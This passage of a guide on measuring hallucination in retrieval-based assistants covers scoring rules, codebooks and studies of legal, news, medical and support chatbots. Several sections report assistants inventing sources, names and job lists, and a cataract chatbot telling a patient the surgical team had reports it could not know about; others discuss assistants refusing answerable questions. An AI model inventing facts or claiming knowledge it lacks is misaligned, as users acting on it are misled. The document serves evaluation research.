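These errors are not equally serious. Kartáč and colleagues had experts rate, from 1 to 5, how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. Their method scores an answer, or part of one, as

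score = 1 − Σ *w*ᵖ(1 − *v*) / Σ *w*ᵖ

where *w* is a claim's harm rating, and *v* is 1 if the quoted source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The exponent *p* is 2.426, which gives claims rated 5 half of the total weight when all five ratings are equally common.

Suppose the engineer rates the four claims, in the order of the table, at 4, 5, 5 and 2. The answer then scores 0.59, with full credit for the dangerous cooling time, because the method compares a claim only with the quoted source and ten minutes does appear in the K60 manual. If the reviewer counts that claim as unsupported because the source doesn't apply, the score falls to 0.22. The harm ratings are also less certain than the support labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among the veterinary experts was 0.62 on support but only 0.47 on harm.

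### Claims that are hard to judge

The advice to replace a sticking valve is true but unsupported. Niu and colleagues count such statements as hallucinations because models often get detailed facts wrong and what they learned in training may be out of date. They also labelled these statements "implicit truth" so that other researchers could treat them differently. The labelled statements may be true, but the annotators did not have to prove it. They make up 13.5% of all the errors marked, and 29% of those in answers to questions. As in the cardiology experiment, a count of unsupported claims can include correct ones.

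A claim can also follow from two passages without appearing in either. Suppose the K40 manual requires a test every 6 months above 80 °C, and the utility's operating log shows its K40 runs at 95 °C. "Our K40 needs a test every 6 months" follows from the two together, but a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find no support for it. The reviewer should write down each premise, find it in a source, and check whether the conclusion follows. Kartáč and colleagues accept a claim if an expert could reasonably infer it from the quoted sources.

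Reviewers risk accepting too much. *Retromorphic Testing* re-annotated Niu and colleagues' data and identified additional errors, of which 39% were generalisations that went beyond the source and 18% were inferences stated as fact. "The K60 and the K40 belong to the same series, so the K60's 24-month interval applies to both" is an error of this kind. A reviewer needs an engineer's knowledge to see that the water temperature makes the inference invalid.

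Sometimes the assistant reports its source accurately, but the source is wrong or out of date. Xu and colleagues illustrate factual recall errors with the answer "Barcelona" to a question about where the footballer Lionel Messi is playing now. A newspaper from 2020 would support that answer. Similarly, an edition of the K40 manual printed before the maker changed the valve might give the old opening pressure of 12 bar. Comparing the answer with the passage can't expose such an error, so the reviewer has to check the source's date and edition and look for later corrections.

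Automated checkers have the same limit. On errors that involve several facts about the world, Xu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter detection model scored only 27 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms. Its score rose to 52 when the researchers gave the model related text from Wikipedia.

### Real citations that do not support the claim

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) divides citation failures into three levels by severity and how hard they are to detect. At the top level, the paper is real and every detail of the reference is correct, but the paper doesn't support the claim. Software can detect an invented paper by searching library catalogues, but detecting a top-level failure requires checking the paper's full text.

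Retrieval makes these errors even harder to spot, because a source that doesn't support the answer is usually still on the right subject. Magesh and colleagues found several legal examples. In one, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money, when the Court had held the opposite.

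Finding a matching sentence in the source isn't always enough to confirm a claim. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that Missouri had made unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour. The Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down in *Byrd*, but the opinion also describes the law, so a reviewer who stopped at the description would have marked the claim as supported. Westlaw's tool credited the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* with recognising users' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game Second Life. The opinion contains very similar words, but the court was reporting what the defendant, the company behind the game, had announced.

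The reviewer therefore has to read past the matching sentence to check whose statement it is and whether the document later rejects it. The K40 manual could mislead a reviewer in the same way. If a revision note read "The former opening pressure of 12 bar no longer applies", a search for "12 bar" would find a sentence that seems, at a glance, to confirm the assistant's mistake.

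## Writing the labelling rules

After checking every claim in an answer, a reviewer still has to label the answer, and someone has to decide which labels count as failures. Published studies differ on which labels they count, and this can change the reported failure rate more than switching to another assistant would.

### One hundred answers, three rates

In an invented example, an engineer reviews 100 of the utility assistant's answers. Seventy are sound. Eight are true but off-topic, like the how-to answer. Ten are correct but cite a passage that doesn't support them. Five are false, and two of those cite a source that doesn't exist, as the nine-month answer does. The other seven are refusals.

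Some vendors would count only the two invented sources. Magesh and colleagues found that one executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, appeared to use "hallucination" only for cases, statutes and regulations that a system had made up. Another executive there defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which could cover all five false answers.

Magesh and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, so they would count 15 of the 100 answers. They class true but irrelevant answers as "incomplete", along with refusals. Huang and colleagues treat true but irrelevant answers as hallucinations, so they would also count the eight off-topic answers, bringing the rate to 23%. In one of their examples, a user asks a model to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model replies that the capital is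 Paris. The reply is true but doesn't follow the instruction.

| Answers | Number | Invented sources only | Incorrect or misgrounded | Off-topic answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70 | – | – | – |
| True but off-topic | 8 | – | – | 8 |
| Correct, but the citation does not support it | 10 | – | 10 | 10 |
| False, citing a source that does not exist | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| False in other ways | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |
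| Refusals | 7 | – | – | – |
| **Hallucination rate** | **100** | **2%** | **15%** | **23%** |

Even the 23% depends on how one reads the survey. Huang and colleagues have a category for answers that conflict with the retrieved text, but a passage that doesn't mention a claim doesn't conflict with it. A strict reader might therefore leave out the ten correct answers whose citations don't support them and report 13%.

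The rate also depends on the denominator. Including the seven refusals lowers it, although the assistant told the engineer nothing in them. Under Magesh and colleagues' definition, excluding the refusals gives 15 out of 93, or 16%, and excluding the off-topic answers as well gives 15 out of 85, or 18%. An assistant that refused half of all questions at random would roughly halve its rate over the full 100 without improving any of its answers.

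### Three legal research tools and GPT-4

In the best-known study of this kind, Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, to check the companies' claims about hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

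They assembled 202 questions and preregistered them, which means they put the questions on record before running them. This prevented them from later picking the ones that the tools got wrong. (They had already tried one, about abortion law.) The questions fell into four categories:

- 80 were general research questions, including practice questions for the bar exam and questions about how one Supreme Court case had treated another.
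- 70 depended on place or time, for instance because appeals courts disagreed or the law had recently changed.
- 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion or when a court decided a case.

The researchers put each question to Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, starting a new conversation every time. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4, which answered without retrieval. They ran the Westlaw tool in late May 2024 and the others in March and April.

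People with legal expertise scored every answer by hand. They first judged whether it was correct and, if it was, whether its sources supported it. They labelled an answer "accurate" if it passed both tests, and "incomplete" if it was a refusal, was irrelevant, or made correct claims without citing anything for them. The last column below excludes incomplete answers from the denominator.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of the rest |
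|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each had 34 hallucinations. But Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, and it often gave no usable answer. Counting incomplete answers as failures raises its failure rate from 17% to 80%. This 63-point increase is much larger than the 26-point gap in hallucination rates between the best and worst products.

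The ranking also changes when incomplete answers count as failures. GPT-4 hallucinated most often, but its failure rate of 51% is the second lowest, between Lexis+ AI at 35% and Westlaw at 58%. The prompt may be part of the reason. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led to fewer refusals and more wrong answers. They gave the commercial tools no such instruction.

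To test the labelling rules, a fourth person rescored 48 of the answers, knowing only the written criteria. Their final label matched the original scorer's on 41 of the 48 (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that a newcomer can apply the rules fairly consistently. It doesn't show that the rules are good, since two people could consistently mislabel every off-topic answer as "incomplete".

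### What the small print does to the numbers

The researchers published their scoring instructions, and several of the details affect the results.

Any false statement, even one irrelevant to the question, makes an answer incorrect. This rule penalizes long answers. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with ten has a 26% chance. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that this gave Westlaw more chances to be wrong.

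The instructions have a label for citing a source that doesn't exist, but scorers applied it only if the answer was otherwise correct, so they didn't label the sources of incorrect answers. In the invented set of 100, both made-up sources appear in false answers, so nobody would have recorded them. The labels therefore can't give the rate of made-up sources, the only rate that some vendors had made promises about.

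An off-topic answer can fit two labels. A true answer that doesn't answer the question is "irrelevant", which counts as a refusal, but a true answer that "does not address the substance of the question" is "partially correct", which counts as correct. The how-to answer about the K40 seems to fit both. Relabelling the eight off-topic answers in the set of 100 as partially correct could raise the accuracy rate from 70% to 78%, if their citations held up, without changing the hallucination rate.

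For questions with a false premise, the label can depend on a single verb. "I cannot find any information on this topic" counts as correct because it implies that the assistant searched and found nothing, while "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" counts as a refusal. Ask Practical Law AI was labelled "incomplete" on 20 of the 22 questions in this category. The distinction makes sense, but slightly rewording a product's stock reply could turn many of its failures into successes.

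### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters told the legal technology news site LawNext that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext pointed out that the "nearly zero" remark was about the Westlaw tool. The executive had added that the company didn't often see a made-up case name or statute, which fits the narrow definition.

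The complaint about the product was fair, but Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the researchers added the tool to the study. It gave accurate answers and hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

LexisNexis objected to the definition. Its chief product officer told LawNext that the researchers had taken a "wider position" on what counts as a hallucination and that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate. The officer said the promise of hallucination-free citations applied to linked citations, which a user can open and read. Magesh and colleagues are right that such a promise is of little use to a lawyer, since a tool could keep it by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling on school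 segregation.

The researchers also anticipated the complaint that their questions were unusually hard. They say they were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, not estimating how often it occurs in everyday use. The 17% and 33% are therefore not the chance that a lawyer's next question will get a bad answer.

### Evidence since 2024

These products no longer represent what lawyers use. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and that Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August. Later evaluations cover newer tools but use different scoring rules.

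The largest evaluation graded by lawyers is *VLAIR*, from the evaluation company Vals AI, whose legal research edition appeared in October 2025. Law firms contributed 200 questions with reference answers. Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on these questions. Practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%.

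It is tempting to read 80% accuracy as a 20% error rate, but the graders gave each answer between 0 and 3 points for accuracy. A 3 means no factual errors. A 2 means that the answer is right overall but has minor errors or omissions. Here are two ways for 100 answers to reach the same score:

| | Answers with 3 points | Answers with 2 points | Answers with 0 points | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
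| First assistant | 80 | 0 | 20 | 240 / 300 = 80% |
| Second assistant | 40 | 60 | 0 | 240 / 300 = 80% |

The first assistant failed completely on a fifth of the questions, while the second was never wrong on the main point. But Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it contains any false statement. Under that rule, up to 60 of the second assistant's answers could be hallucinations, compared with at most 20 of the first's.

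The lawyers received fewer zeros overall than the AI products, and Vals AI suggests that they lost marks because their short answers left out parts of the model answer. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission regulates nonprofit organisations, they scored 18% for a reply that omitted the exceptions. A firm that mainly wants to avoid wrong advice might prefer the lawyers' record to the AI products' higher average.

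Vals AI's scale has no label for off-topic answers. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognised these as securities terms and scored 100%. Some AI products answered as if the question were about real estate. The results record this only as low accuracy, so readers can't distinguish it from a mistake about securities law.

The scale also gives 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer, but the graders didn't always follow it. When ChatGPT declined to give the limits on campaign contributions and suggested official websites instead, they gave it an average of half a point, "for unknown reasons" according to Vals AI. If the rules have no label for a reasonable refusal, graders will tend to make one up.

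Neither company in the Stanford study took part in the Vals AI legal research study. Vals AI tests a product only with its vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Some vendors had signed up for legal research when it was part of an earlier Vals AI study, but opted out once it became a separate study. The published scores may therefore come from vendors that expected to do well. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one participant.

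*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools from both companies. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states and compared the answers with a survey that attorneys at the US Department of Labor compile by hand. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, whereas Lexis+ AI too often answered "no" and found only 29% of the provisions the attorneys had listed.

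The attorneys' list was also incomplete. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped to build, scored 83% at first. The researchers then checked its apparent errors against the statutes and found that many were provisions the attorneys had missed. Counting those as correct raised its score to 92%. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat this check for the commercial tools, so the corrected score isn't comparable with theirs. Lexis+ AI had found two of the five states that the attorneys left off a list of self-employment programmes, but both counted as errors under the original answer key.

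Thomson Reuters has also published an evaluation, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks from the company's own benchmark. Alexander, who works for the company, argues that the choice of tasks determines what good performance means. That is true, and it is a reason for someone other than the vendor to choose the tasks.

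Court records show that the problem persists, but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a public tracker has counted 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks. None of the later evaluations described here used Magesh and colleagues' labels, so they can't show whether the 17% and 33% rates have fallen.

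### A codebook

A codebook contains the labels and rules that reviewers follow. The simplest way to avoid the problems above is to label each property of an answer separately and leave the word "hallucination" out of the codebook. Anyone can then calculate a hallucination rate using the definition they prefer.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, make a similar argument about law. In their main example, a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An assistant says yes and cites a real rule that sets a 30-day limit for appeals, but the next paragraph of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore label separately whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it applies to the case,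 and whether the assistant should have answered at all. They have tried these labels only on 18 short answers they wrote themselves, which shows that the labels can be told apart but not how often each failure occurs.

The codebook below adapts these ideas to the pump manuals. Unless the table gives another question, the user has asked "How often must the K40's relief valve be tested?"

| Property | Label | Use it when | Example |
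|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive (whole answer) | Yes | The answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true | "Every 9 months." |
| | Partly | It addresses only some of what the user asked | Asked for the interval and the opening pressure: "It should open at 10 bar." |
| | No | It addresses something else | "Raise the discharge pressure slowly." |
| Correct (each claim) | True | Evidence beyond the cited passage confirms it | "Every 6 months above 80 °C." |
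| | False | Such evidence refutes it | "Every 9 months." |
| | Unknown | The reviewer can't find out | "Most operators test it more often." |
| Grounded (each claim) | Supported | The source backs the claim and applies | "Every 6 months above 80 °C (K40 manual, section 9.2)." |
| | Inapplicable | The source backs the claim but covers another case | "Every 24 months (K60 manual, section 7.1)." |
| | Unsupported | The source is silent or contradicts the claim | "It should open at 12 bar (K40 manual, section 9.3)." |
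| | No such source | The source does not exist | "Every 9 months (K40 manual, section 14.3)." |
| | Uncited | The claim has no source | "Every 12 months." |
| Refusal (whole answer) | Proper | The documents hold no answer | Asked how long the valve lasts: "The manuals do not give its lifetime." |
| | Wrongful | The documents do hold the answer | "The manuals do not give a test interval." |
| | None | The assistant did not refuse | "Every 12 months." |
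| Severity (each fault) | 1, minor | Nobody would act differently because of it | The answer gets the manual's year of publication wrong |
| | 2, serious | It would mislead the user or waste work | "Every 3 months", which means needless shutdowns |
| | 3, dangerous | Acting on it could injure someone or cause major damage | "Let the pump cool for 10 minutes first." |

The domain expert grades the severity of errors, using grades based on two sources. Vals AI's accuracy scale distinguishes errors that leave an answer reliable from errors that cast doubt on all of it. Taranukhin and Shwartz ask whether the user would plausibly act differently if the truth of a claim changed.

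Real answers often mix good and bad material, so reviewers also need rules for combining labels:

- Label every claim first. The answer as a whole then takes the worst label that any of its claims received for each property, and the highest severity grade. Magesh and colleagues use a similar "most serious offense" rule for citations. Keep the labels for the individual claims too, because otherwise long answers will look worse simply for being long.
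- Label the sources of false claims as well as true ones. This preserves the count of invented sources.
- If one citation follows two claims, check it against both. If it supports only the second, label the first "uncited".
- If an answer gives the K60's interval as the K40's, it is responsive but false. If it openly says "The K60 needs a test every 24 months", it is true but not responsive.
- Padding doesn't make an answer unresponsive, but its claims get labels like any others.
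- An assistant may refuse and then answer anyway: "The manuals do not give the valve's lifetime, but such valves usually last ten years." Label the refusal "proper", and then label the claim about ten years separately.
- If the question has a false premise, a responsive answer corrects it. If the question is missing a necessary detail, such as the model of pump, asking for that detail counts as a proper refusal.
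- If an answer contradicts the answer key but cites a passage that seems to support it, check the key before marking the answer wrong. Apply this rule to every assistant in the comparison.

The earlier four-claim answer about testing the K40's relief valve shows how the rules combine. It is responsive because it addresses the question, and it contains no refusal. Two of its claims, the opening pressure and the cooling time, are false, and the engineer grades both as dangerous. The advice to replace a sticking valve is true but unsupported, and the engineer might grade it as minor because following it would do no harm. The whole answer is therefore labelled responsive, false and unsupported, with a severity of 3. Under the narrowest vendor definition, it contains no hallucination because every section it cites exists.

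## Choosing the questions and the setting

Two teams can apply the same codebook to the same assistant and report very different failure rates, because the rate depends on the questions they ask. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, journalists graded four AI assistants' answers to 30 news questions. Excluding problems with sources, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant fault, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The six most troublesome questions averaged 44%, and the six least troublesome averaged 15%.

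### What makes a test resemble real use

An evaluation is most informative about everyday use when it tests the product people use, with its real documents, on users' own questions and in conversations like theirs.

Real questions are often messy. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment…*, studied CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for cataract surgery patients at an eye hospital in Bangalore and the relatives looking after them. Some users split a question over several messages, such as "No one has called us?", "For operation" and "Which number to call?" One patient wrote only "Reports?", which an expert writing test questions would probably not have thought of. The bot replied that the surgical team already had the patient's test reports, although it had no access to that information.

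The best source of questions is therefore the assistant's own log. Before launch, a team can use questions people already ask elsewhere. The EBU and BBC started from what their audiences typed into search engines, and the utility could collect its engineers' emails to the pump maker.

Testers should put the questions to the finished product, because it may do more than search and write. *Towards Reliable Agents* (Wang, Harjono and Lawrence, 2025) describes an assistant for students on a computer science course at the University of British Columbia. In 2024 it answered 21% of questions by reusing a stored answer to a very similar earlier question. Testing only the search step and the model would have missed those answers. Such a feature could be risky in the utility's assistant, because a question about the K40's relief valve might be similar enough to one about the K60's to bring up the wrong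 pump's answer.

The corpus should also be the real one, with its duplicates, gaps and old editions. Testing an assistant on the K40 manual alone can't show whether it would confuse the K40 with the K60. Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, loaded an assistant with the current design documents for a large computer network and the settings of 166 devices from the previous year's network. An engineer who asks such an assistant how a router is set up could get last year's answer, and testing on a tidied corpus would hide that risk. The team should also record the date of the corpus, because its contents change. CataractBot's experts approved 66% of its answers in the first four weeks and 85% in the last four, after the hospital had added many of their corrections to the corpus.

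Follow-up messages expose failures that single questions can't, including the conversational drift described earlier. When CataractBot's experts asked patients for their identification number, some patients sent it, and the bot replied "I don't know" because it couldn't connect the number with the earlier question. A team can write short scripts, such as two questions about the K60 followed by one about the K40. But a user's second message depends on the assistant's first reply, so a fixed script may stop making sense halfway through, and experts should also hold some unscripted conversations. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* (Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2025), four trainee anaesthetists questioned a simulated patient until they knew enough to plan treatment, asking an average of 27 questions per case.

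### Writing a test set in advance

A test set lets a team put the same questions to every version of an assistant, with the correct answers worked out beforehand. It can also include rare but important questions, such as what to do if a relief valve jams open, which might not appear in a year of logs. But it contains only the questions its writers thought to ask.

Wang and colleagues tested and deployed assistants of the same basic design, but the documents covered far fewer of the questions in deployment. For the test, GPT-4o wrote questions from seven university textbooks and people checked them, so the documents covered the subject of every question. When an assistant was deployed in a computer science course, teaching assistants judged that 86% of the 451 questions asked in 2024 needed material that the corpus lacked. They still rated 67% of the answers as helpful, not counting questions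 that had no valid answer, so the model probably filled many of the gaps from its training. They labelled 6% as harmful or wrong.

The researchers concluded that missing material was a bigger problem than poor search for small, specialised collections like theirs. A team with only the textbook questions would have had little reason to suspect this and might have spent its time improving the search. People who write questions while reading the corpus tend to write questions it covers, so experts should write at least some of theirs before opening the documents.

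Even a good test set measures failure only for a particular use. Trewren and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in five fictional surgical cases. They gave it the full text of the cases, so it didn't need to search for passages. The two people who had edited the cases then graded its 547 answers and found no hallucinations, although 79 answers (14%) contained details that were not in the case descriptions. For example, when a trainee asked about insulin doses, the model made up precise figures.

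The researchers wanted the model to add plausible details, because a patient who can't describe their own diet isn't realistic. They counted an addition as a hallucination only if it was medically unreasonable. They also warned that made-up insulin doses could lead to a wrong prescription in a hospital. A hospital that wanted to use the same model to answer questions from patients' records therefore couldn't rely much on the finding of zero hallucinations.

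### Auditing public products from outside

Outside auditors ask questions of a publicly available product and grade its answers. They don't need the vendor's permission, so the vendor can't keep a poor result out of the study. But they usually can't see the logs, the prompt or the retrieved passages.

The EBU and BBC ran one of the largest audits of this kind, with 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries working in 14 languages. They put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025, starting a new conversation each time. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions, plus 353 answers to questions individual broadcasters had added. The organisers hid which assistant had written each answer and told the journalists to judge it by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that later news wouldn't count against it.

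The journalists graded each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- whether the sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added opinions or value judgements that the cited source did not contain
- whether it gave enough context for a reader who was new to the subject.

For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. By this standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind.

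| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's poor result comes mostly from its sourcing, a category that includes giving no sources. The four assistants were almost equally accurate, with significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers. None of the five criteria covers whether an answer addresses the question, so the audit can't measure how often answers were off topic. A journalist who noticed an off-topic answer had to record it under another heading, such as context.

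The news audit used realistic questions and free products, but it differed from real use in two ways. Every prompt began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible, which few users would type. This request may have caused some of the errors, such as ChatGPT citing the Wikipedia article about Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, when Yle asked who the Pope was. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites also lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants could read more news than usual.

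From a longer list of common searches, the organisers kept the 30 questions on which the most broadcasters had published something. This was fair to the assistants, but the main test hardly covered what they do when there is nothing to find. In the full study, which included the broadcasters' own questions, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

Broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want regulators to hold AI companies to account for how they treat news. However, their project teams checked that each significant issue had clear evidence. That check would be more likely to remove false alarms than to find errors the journalists had missed.

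The study compares its results with those of an earlier BBC audit, which used answers from December 2024. Among answers graded by the BBC, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. This probably reflects some real improvement, especially as the first audit used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. But the organisers had to choose the later questions further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. Easier questions may therefore explain part of the fall.

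The EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still gave the figures from October 2025, which describe products that have since changed. For example, the free version of ChatGPT had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the study came out.

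### Reviewing live answers

Live review uses real questions that people ask the actual product when they need an answer. The main difficulty is getting the experts to judge every answer, because they usually have other work to do.

CataractBot sent each answer to the patient or relative at once, marked as unverified. It then sent the question and answer to an expert to judge whether the answer was "accurate and complete". Doctors checked medical answers, and patient coordinators checked logistical ones, such as those about appointments and insurance. If an expert chose "No", the user received a message to wait for a corrected answer. Over 24 weeks, 318 patients and relatives sent 1,992 messages, and seven experts shared the checking.

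| | Medical | Logistical |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sent for checking | 1,268 | 529 |
| Answers that got no verdict | 8 | 123 |
| Marked "No", as a share of those with a verdict | 15.47% | 30.54% |
| "I don't know" replies | 9.30% | 23.25% |

The bot seems to have done twice as badly on logistics as on medicine, but a "No" verdict did not always mean the answer was false. Of all the "No" verdicts, 45% were on "I don't know" replies, which the experts could fairly call incomplete. Many of these replies were proper refusals under the pump codebook, because the documents had no answer or the question was about one patient's own records. The failure rate was 18% counting every "No" verdict, but the researchers found hallucinations in only 5 queries, or 0.25%.

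Because of the missing verdicts, the share of logistical answers that deserved a "No" could be anywhere from 23%, if all 123 unchecked answers were fine, to 47%, if they were all bad. For medical answers, the range is only 15% to 16%. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the unchecked logistical answers mainly to a surge of questions, many of them repeated, on the day before surgery. Coordinators also had little to gain from checking these answers, because an answer about one patient's appointment couldn't go into the bot's documents and so didn't reduce their future work.

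Experts marked 319 answers "No" but supplied only 301 corrections, despite automatic reminders. In the other 18 cases, the bot had said a corrected answer would follow, but none did.

Experts also disagreed. One doctor approved advice to wait ten days after surgery before washing hair, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions ended up in the documents, so the bot gave different answers at different times and doctors kept correcting them. In a live review, whether an answer counts as an error may therefore sometimes depend on which doctor is on duty.

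*Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?* (Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi, 2024) examines a support desk at AFAS, a Dutch business software company. Its staff put customers' questions to a retrieval-augmented chatbot, check the answers, and pass on the good ones. The researchers examined 500 answers that staff had accepted or rejected, with a short reason for each rejection. One researcher also spent a day watching an employee with 12 years' experience. The three most common faults were that an answer was untrue, unrelated to the question or incomplete. Staff came to distinguish false answers from off-topic ones by deciding what they could send to a customer.

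AFAS then added a button for rating how true an answer was, from 1 to 5. Staff chose which answers to rate, and in the later of two samples they rated 154. They gave the lowest score to 32 of these answers (21%) and the highest to 82 (53%). Busy people may be more likely to rate an answer that annoyed or impressed them, so the 21% isn't an error rate. Some true answers also got three points or fewer because an employee knew a better solution that wasn't in the documents, so the ratings didn't measure truth alone.

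The support desk's questions also differ from those its customers would type. Staff know the software's vocabulary and began rewording questions to get better answers from the chatbot. AFAS hopes to eventually send some answers to customers without a human check, so it would first need to test the chatbot on questions as customers word them.

Nakamura and Eguchi report a more recent trial, held in June 2025 at ShowNet, a demonstration network built each year for a trade fair in Tokyo. For two weeks, 105 engineers used an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that could search the network's documents, send commands to its devices and read the team's list of jobs. The engineers rated only 389 of its 4,007 answers (about 10%), and 68% of the ratings were positive.

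| Group | Share of answers rated | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Senior engineers who ran the network | 19% | 71% |
| Junior engineers | 8% | 70% |
| Specialists from equipment makers | 6% | 44% |

The specialists were much less satisfied, though they gave only 32 ratings. Nakamura and Eguchi think this is because the specialists had received slides instead of a proper briefing, and so asked for things the assistant couldn't do. Specialists may also spot errors about their own equipment that others would miss, but the senior engineers were also experts and were as positive as the juniors. If the briefing was the reason, developers who test their own assistant will tend to get overly favorable results, because they know which requests it can't handle and avoid them.

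Some of the worst answers came when the assistant's sources didn't contain the information requested. When an engineer asked for the names of certain team members, the assistant made them up. Another engineer asked which jobs a particular organisation had been assigned, and the assistant invented every job it listed.

The utility can draw answers at random from its log and require a verdict on each one, so that it doesn't rely on whichever answers people choose to rate. It should also check that the log holds everything a reviewer needs. CataractBot answered "I don't know" to 27% of voice messages, but the researchers couldn't listen to them because the hospital, for privacy reasons, had not kept the recordings.

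| Setting | Best for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test set written in advance | Comparing versions; rare and dangerous cases | Questions and wordings the writers didn't think of |
| Outside audit | Checking what the public gets, without the vendor's consent | Users' real mix of questions; the retrieved passages |
| Review of live answers | Finding out what users ask and how the product copes | Rare cases; answers without a verdict; people who have given up on the assistant |

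A team that runs its own assistant can take most of its questions from the assistant's log and have experts write the rest.

### Which questions to include

Ordinary questions should make up the largest group, because they are what users ask most. Drawing them at random from the log is better than choosing them by hand, since people tend to pick the interesting ones. They also show whether an assistant refuses too often.

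An assistant is especially likely to invent something when asked **questions with no answer in the corpus**. Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, tested this in Berlin with patients about to have a hip replacement. During the consent consultation before surgery, a doctor typed the patients' questions into ChatGPT and read the answers aloud. Doctors corrected any errors before the consultation ended. Twelve patients got answers from the model alone. For another twelve, the model was given the hospital's own document about the operation and was instructed to use only that document.

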